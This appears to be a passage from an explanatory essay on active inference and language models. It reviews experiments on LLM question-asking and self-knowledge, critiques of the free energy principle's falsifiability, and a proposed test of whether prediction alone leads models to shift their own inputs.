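Dutta and colleagues used this arithmetic to test how well language models choose questions on their own. A model had to identify a hidden item from a table by asking about one attribute per turn, such as whether a place is coastal. The answers were always true, so the researchers knew exactly how many candidates remained. Some tables listed 25 or 100 animals, cars or places, with yes-or-no attributes. Others listed up to 300 abstract objects, with attributes that could take up to five values.

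The models were compared with an optimal questioner, a program that finds the sequence of questions that needs the fewest turns on average. This is a stricter standard than always choosing the question with the largest immediate gain, because the question that looks best now can leave candidates that are hard to split later.

The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4. They narrowed down the candidates steadily but asked more questions than the optimal questioner. Dutta and colleagues show this gap in charts of the remaining uncertainty but don't report how many extra questions each model asked. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had turned off the models' tools, whereas an agent that can run code could compute the best question.

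*QuestBench* found a similar weakness on problems that lacked one necessary piece of information. Models chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning tasks, and they sometimes failed to identify what was missing even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

Dutta and colleagues then added a rule for choosing questions. GPT-4o had to write product descriptions for a simulated user who wanted a particular tone, length and format but hadn't specified them. Without questions, 1 of 24 descriptions passed an automatic check, at about 112 tokens each. With a rule that allowed up to two questions, 9 passed, at about 219 tokens each.

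The improvement is large, but the researchers had set the rule to give more weight to format and length than to tone. The check covered only format and length. The experiment therefore shows that asking about the right things helps, but it does not show that the rule can identify them. The researchers also warn that an agent that is good at gathering information could extract sensitive details from people, and they recommend limits on what it may ask.

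### The overlap with reinforcement learning

Critics can object that all of this is reinforcement learning or Bayesian experimental design under another name. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the information it is expected to provide, and statisticians have done so since. In the question game, the agent has no preference between the possible answers, so expected free energy reduces to exactly this measure. Other researchers use expected information gain without the rest of active inference. *GuessingGame* (2025) analysed 858 games in which a language model had to identify a hidden object, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain shortened the expected game by 43%.

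Friston and colleagues answer that Bayesian reinforcement learning is a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a precise preference for one outcome, reward, and hardly any preference about the rest. But the translation also works in the other direction. Dutta and colleagues show that a reinforcement learning agent has essentially the same objective as an active inference agent if its reward at each step is

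log preference + λ × (information gain) − ambiguity

where λ sets the value of information and ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state. They accept that the contrast between the approaches is "not categorical", since reinforcement learning can include bonuses for information and active inference can use the algorithms of reinforcement learning.

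Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the white paper, is more critical. In a 2024 retrospective, he described trying during his doctorate to scale up active inference by replacing its small probability tables with deep neural networks. The method worked, but its results were similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. He concluded that the two frameworks differ mainly in how they represent reward, and that active inference has no "secret sauce" for practical tasks.

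Millidge also examined the claim that active inference explores better. He found that the published derivations of expected free energy were either wrong or assumed their conclusions. In his analysis, an agent has a drive to gain information when it tries to match its outcomes to a desired distribution, but not when it simply maximises expected utility. Curiosity therefore depends on which objective the designer picks, and in reinforcement learning it can be added to the reward as a bonus.

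An agent that only maximises utility will also look for information it expects to use. In the T-maze, an agent that valued only cheese would visit the cue first if it could plan two steps ahead. Wilson and colleagues limited their agent to planning one step ahead, so it visited the cue for the information alone.

Like competing agents, AXIOM receives a reward from each game. Its advantage probably comes more from its built-in assumptions about objects than from how active inference defines goals, and a reinforcement learning agent could use a model with the same assumptions.

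Dutta and colleagues defend active inference as a convenient language for designing agents. It makes the engineer state separately what the agent believes, what each question could reveal and which outcomes matter. If the agent then asks a pointless question, the engineer can check which of the three was wrong.

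## Whether the framework can be proved wrong

An engineer who specifies an agent's beliefs and preferences can discover that she specified one of them incorrectly. Critics of the free energy principle say that no observation could prove the principle itself wrong, because it fits whatever a surviving system does. If the same is true of active inference, calling a language model an active inference agent does not help us predict what the model will do.

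### The charge

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make AI safer, argues that the free energy principle is a tautology. It applies by definition to anything that keeps itself intact, so it holds whether an animal in a dark room turns on the light or sits in the dark and survives. Byrnes imagines a very simple organism that survives in a perfectly uniform environment, where there is nothing to learn. The principle covers this organism too, so it can't imply that organisms must learn about their surroundings.

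A tautology can still be useful. Every mathematical theorem is one, including Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities from symmetries and which physicists can hardly avoid. But Byrnes objects that he has never seen a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. We can say that a thermostat predicts a constant temperature and uses the heater to make the prediction come true. Thinking of it as a feedback controller, though, makes it much easier to work out what happens if its spring sticks, or if the heater needs a signal from two thermostats before it turns on.

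The 2025 preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* is harsher. It argues that proponents relabel ordinary feedback control as active inference and count every outcome as support. It also claims that the principle has never produced a new, testable prediction about the brain or behaviour, and that scientists should retire it immediately.

Byrnes does not object to more specific ideas, such as the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference. That hypothesis may be true or false, and he has no problem with its calculations including a term called variational free energy. He objects to the free energy principle as a theory of everything the brain does, so his criticism does not apply to most of predictive processing.

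### How defenders reply

Colombo and Wright, in *First principles in the life sciences*, complain that the status of the free energy principle is unclear. Part of the confusion comes from mixing different kinds of claim. The claim that free energy is never lower than surprise is mathematical, and a proof settles it. The claim that the visual system works by sending prediction errors is empirical, and recordings from the brain could contradict it. The claim that all living things minimise free energy is a general one about nature, and the mathematical proof is not evidence for it.

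Many defenders accept that the principle is only mathematics and say that evidence bears on the models people build with it. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which uses active inference to model how people make visual decisions, describes the principle as a set of axioms for building models. This answers the objection that the principle can't be proved wrong, since nobody expects to refute calculus by experiment. But it also means that the principle gives no reason to believe the models built with it, and that a model's success supports only the assumptions its builder added.

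Roman Leventov, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Kulveit, gives a different answer in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He thinks active inference makes substantive claims even though the principle doesn't. The principle concerns what a system's internal states encode about the present. Active inference adds that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses its actions by expected free energy. Leventov finds the usual derivation of active inference from the principle unconvincing, so he treats it as merely inspired by the principle. He also treats it as a theory that can be wrong, and thinks it is wrong as a general theory in its current form, because most agents can't combine all their beliefs into a single coherent probability distribution.

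Leventov's main evidence is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which researchers connected cultures of human or rodent neurons to a simulated game of Pong. Following active inference, they gave a culture predictable stimulation when it hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The cultures improved within five minutes, and the controls did not. This result counts against the claim that the theory has never led to a new prediction. However, a simpler possible explanation is that random stimulation disrupted whatever activity came before a miss and left the activity before a hit intact, which would let the neurons improve without any model of the game.

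Active inference can also fail as an explanation. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that the framework has not explained how agents pick out what is relevant in a new situation, a problem that no other framework in cognitive science has solved either. But some defenders accept that even a thermostat is technically an active inference agent, and if so, it means little that a language model is one.

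Beren Millidge argued in 2020 that we can compare principles even if we can't refute them. According to the principle of least action in physics, objects move in a way that minimises a quantity called the action. For any motion we observe, we could probably find a definition of the action that fits, so this principle is unfalsifiable too. Millidge invented a rival, the "principle of prime action", according to which the action is always a prime number. This could also fit any motion, but the definitions it required would probably be far more complicated. We could therefore prefer the principle that lets us state the laws of nature in the shortest computer program.

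Millidge also asked whether real systems meet the conditions of the free energy principle. In the version he examined, a system had to be in a steady state, but living things age and die. Leventov replies that a version from 2022 does not require a steady state.

Comparing principles by simplicity is reasonable, but it doesn't favour active inference as a description of language models. Developers wrote the training procedure, so we already have a short and exact description of it. Active inference is worth adding only if it predicts something we would otherwise miss.

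Other critics accuse Friston of confusing the map with the territory, by modelling a system as if it made inferences and then concluding that it really makes them. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that this is no confusion, because the free energy principle is a map of the part of the territory "which behaves as if it were a map". Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, compares this to treating the moon as a sphere. That description is exact enough for an astronomer tracking the moon's orbit, but an astronaut landing there needs to know about the craters.

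This shows that the description is legitimate, but not that it is informative. Ramstead and colleagues accept that most things behave like maps at some level, since any two things that affect each other carry information about each other. In this sense a rock estimates the temperature of the air. Treating the moon as a sphere is also informative, because it lets the astronomer predict where the moon will be next month and check whether she was right.

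### Which claims about language models could fail

Calling a model's outputs the active states of its Markov blanket only redescribes the model, so no experiment could count against that description. But Kulveit and colleagues also make claims about what models can do and how they will change. These claims don't follow from the free energy principle, so the charge of tautology doesn't apply to them.

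| Claim | Timing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text is enough to learn about the world | After the evidence | Good predictors that fail whenever a task requires knowledge of the world |
| Models hallucinate because their training text lacks a stable viewpoint | After the evidence | Training on documents in a more systematic order makes no difference |
| Models become more self-aware as the action-perception loop tightens | Before the evidence | A tighter loop adds no self-knowledge |
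| Prediction error alone leads models to change the world | Before the evidence | No pull on the world without rewards |

Kulveit and colleagues describe the first claim as "obvious in hindsight". Their account of hallucination also came after the fact, but it suggests an experiment that developers could run.

The last two are real predictions, but they are imprecise. Kulveit and colleagues don't say how much self-awareness should increase when the loop tightens by a given amount, or how long that should take. If self-awareness failed to rise, a defender could always say that the loop was still too slow or that successive models were too different.

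### What models know about themselves

Several experiments have tested whether a model knows things about itself that an outside observer doesn't. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. Before training, models that had to reply without first reasoning in writing did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

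The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's predictions about itself relied only on those facts, the second should predict its behaviour equally well. But Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed too. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

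This training fed a model's outputs back to it, as Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. But it directly rewarded the model for predicting itself correctly, and the questions were about what the model would write, not the effects of its writing. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may answer by internally computing what it would have written. If so, it can predict its own outputs without ever having seen the effects of its actions.

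Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models with games instead of asking them about themselves. In one game, a model could answer a difficult question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim was for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong should pass on those questions. Ackerman measured how closely a model's choices followed its earlier success on the same questions, after accounting for superficial signs of difficulty such as length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

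In a second game, the model was told that its earlier answer was wrong and had to give a different one without seeing the original. Some recent models had modest success, which suggests that they could predict their own first answer.

Newer models generally did better at both games, as we would expect if a tightening loop made models more self-aware. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and later training. Ackerman found differences between equally capable models and suspects that later training is partly responsible.

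In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior, such as a particular word of their next answer or their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time).

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. Afterwards it could often say what its first word would be, although nobody had trained it to answer that question. This could be self-knowledge without any reward, but the researchers allowed only the 50 labels as answers, so a model that ignored the question about itself and responded to the original prompt would also have been right.

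*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in other experiments. Researchers at Anthropic had altered the internal activity of Claude models to represent a particular concept, and the models sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. In these trials, four openly available models still often reported that someone had altered their internal activity. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying its source.

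Other results are mixed. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own internal activity predicts the correctness of its answers better than other models' activity does. Where the models disagreed, it did so for factual questions but not for mathematics. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models can't judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, any better than another model that reads the same text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings on some tasks, but not reliably.

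These experiments don't test the 2023 prediction, because none of them compared a tight loop with a loose one. They do show that a model can gain some self-knowledge without a loop through the outside world, so a rise in self-knowledge would be weak evidence that such a loop had caused it.

### Feeding outputs back into training

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on recycled outputs in *Nature* in 2024. They trained several generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. Rare content gradually disappeared and the text got worse, though much less so when they kept 10% of the original human text.

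The experiment shows that errors accumulate when models learn from their own output. It doesn't show that models steer anything, because these models had no world to act on. Each one saw only a sample of its predecessor's text, and rare items can drop out of a sample by chance. This can explain why the training data came to resemble text the models already gave high probability, without the pull that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

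In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent acts in an environment, and researchers use the resulting states as training data, without any external reward. The agent can learn from these states what its actions do. But the method also uses demonstrations by experts, who were trying to complete the tasks, so the agent may have learned its goals from them.

The same problem arises whenever a model learns from records of purposeful behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict records of interaction can learn both how the environment responds and how to act in it. For example, a model trained to predict a chess player's games will learn to play to win. It needs no reward to do this, but its apparent goal comes from the player.

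### Why rewards make the evidence hard to read

Today, the training that most closely links a model's actions to their observed results also rewards success. If this training makes a model more persistent and better at judging its own abilities, active inference predicts these changes because the model has observed the results of its actions, while reinforcement learning predicts them because they earn more reward. More agentic behaviour after such training therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

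The overlap between the two theories makes the framework harder to prove wrong, because a defender can treat a reward as a prior preference and count any success of reinforcement learning as a success of active inference. To test the 2023 claim, we need to close the loop without adding a reward and see what happens.

### A test that could separate them

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) suggests how to design such a test. It studies whether learning systems change their own future inputs to make their task easier, using environments so simple that a learner should do this if its training method exposes it to the incentive.

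For example, suppose a language model writes either A or B in a log on each turn. The environment adds the digit 7 after every A and a random digit after every B. Once the model has learned this rule, the digit after A carries no surprise and the digit after B carries 2.303 nats. The random digits reveal nothing about the world, so curiosity gives the model no reason to prefer B.

We start with a model that writes each of the two letters half the time and record 10,000 turns. We then train a successor only to predict this log, let it write the next log, and continue for 20 generations. The program has to pick letters at random according to the model's probabilities, because always picking the more likely letter would create a trend by itself. We also swap the roles of the letters in half the runs, in case models are biased toward the letter A.

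If prediction alone creates no pull, the share of A will change only by chance. The standard deviation of this change is 0.5 percentage points after one generation and about 2.2 points after 20. If the share regularly reached 60%, we could rule out chance, and the result would support Kulveit and colleagues.

Two comparison groups would show what caused any change. In one, each successor trains on logs from an unrelated series of models, so it learns how the environment works but gets no data on the results of its own choices. In the other, models also get a reward for writing B. If the share of A stays near half without rewards and B comes to dominate with them, then rewards explain the behaviour, which would count against the claim that prediction error is enough. Defenders would have to state in advance how large the models must be and what preferences they start with, because otherwise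 they could explain any result after the fact.

The same experiment could test self-awareness if several models wrote unsigned entries in one log. Each model would have to work out which entries were its own, for example by writing an unusual sequence of letters and looking for it. Kulveit and colleagues should expect models trained on their own logs to do this better than models trained on other models' logs.

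The basic version would probably show no pull, because a successor that predicts accurately keeps its predecessor's proportions. But the result could change if researchers ran many series and copied those with the lowest prediction error. The average surprise per turn, counting both the letter and the digit, is 1.844 nats with A at 50% and 1.594 nats with A at 60%. Selection would therefore favour series that had drifted towards A by chance, and A would spread. *Hidden Incentives* found a similar effect when it added an outer process that selected among learners. Such a pull would come from developers keeping the models that predict best.
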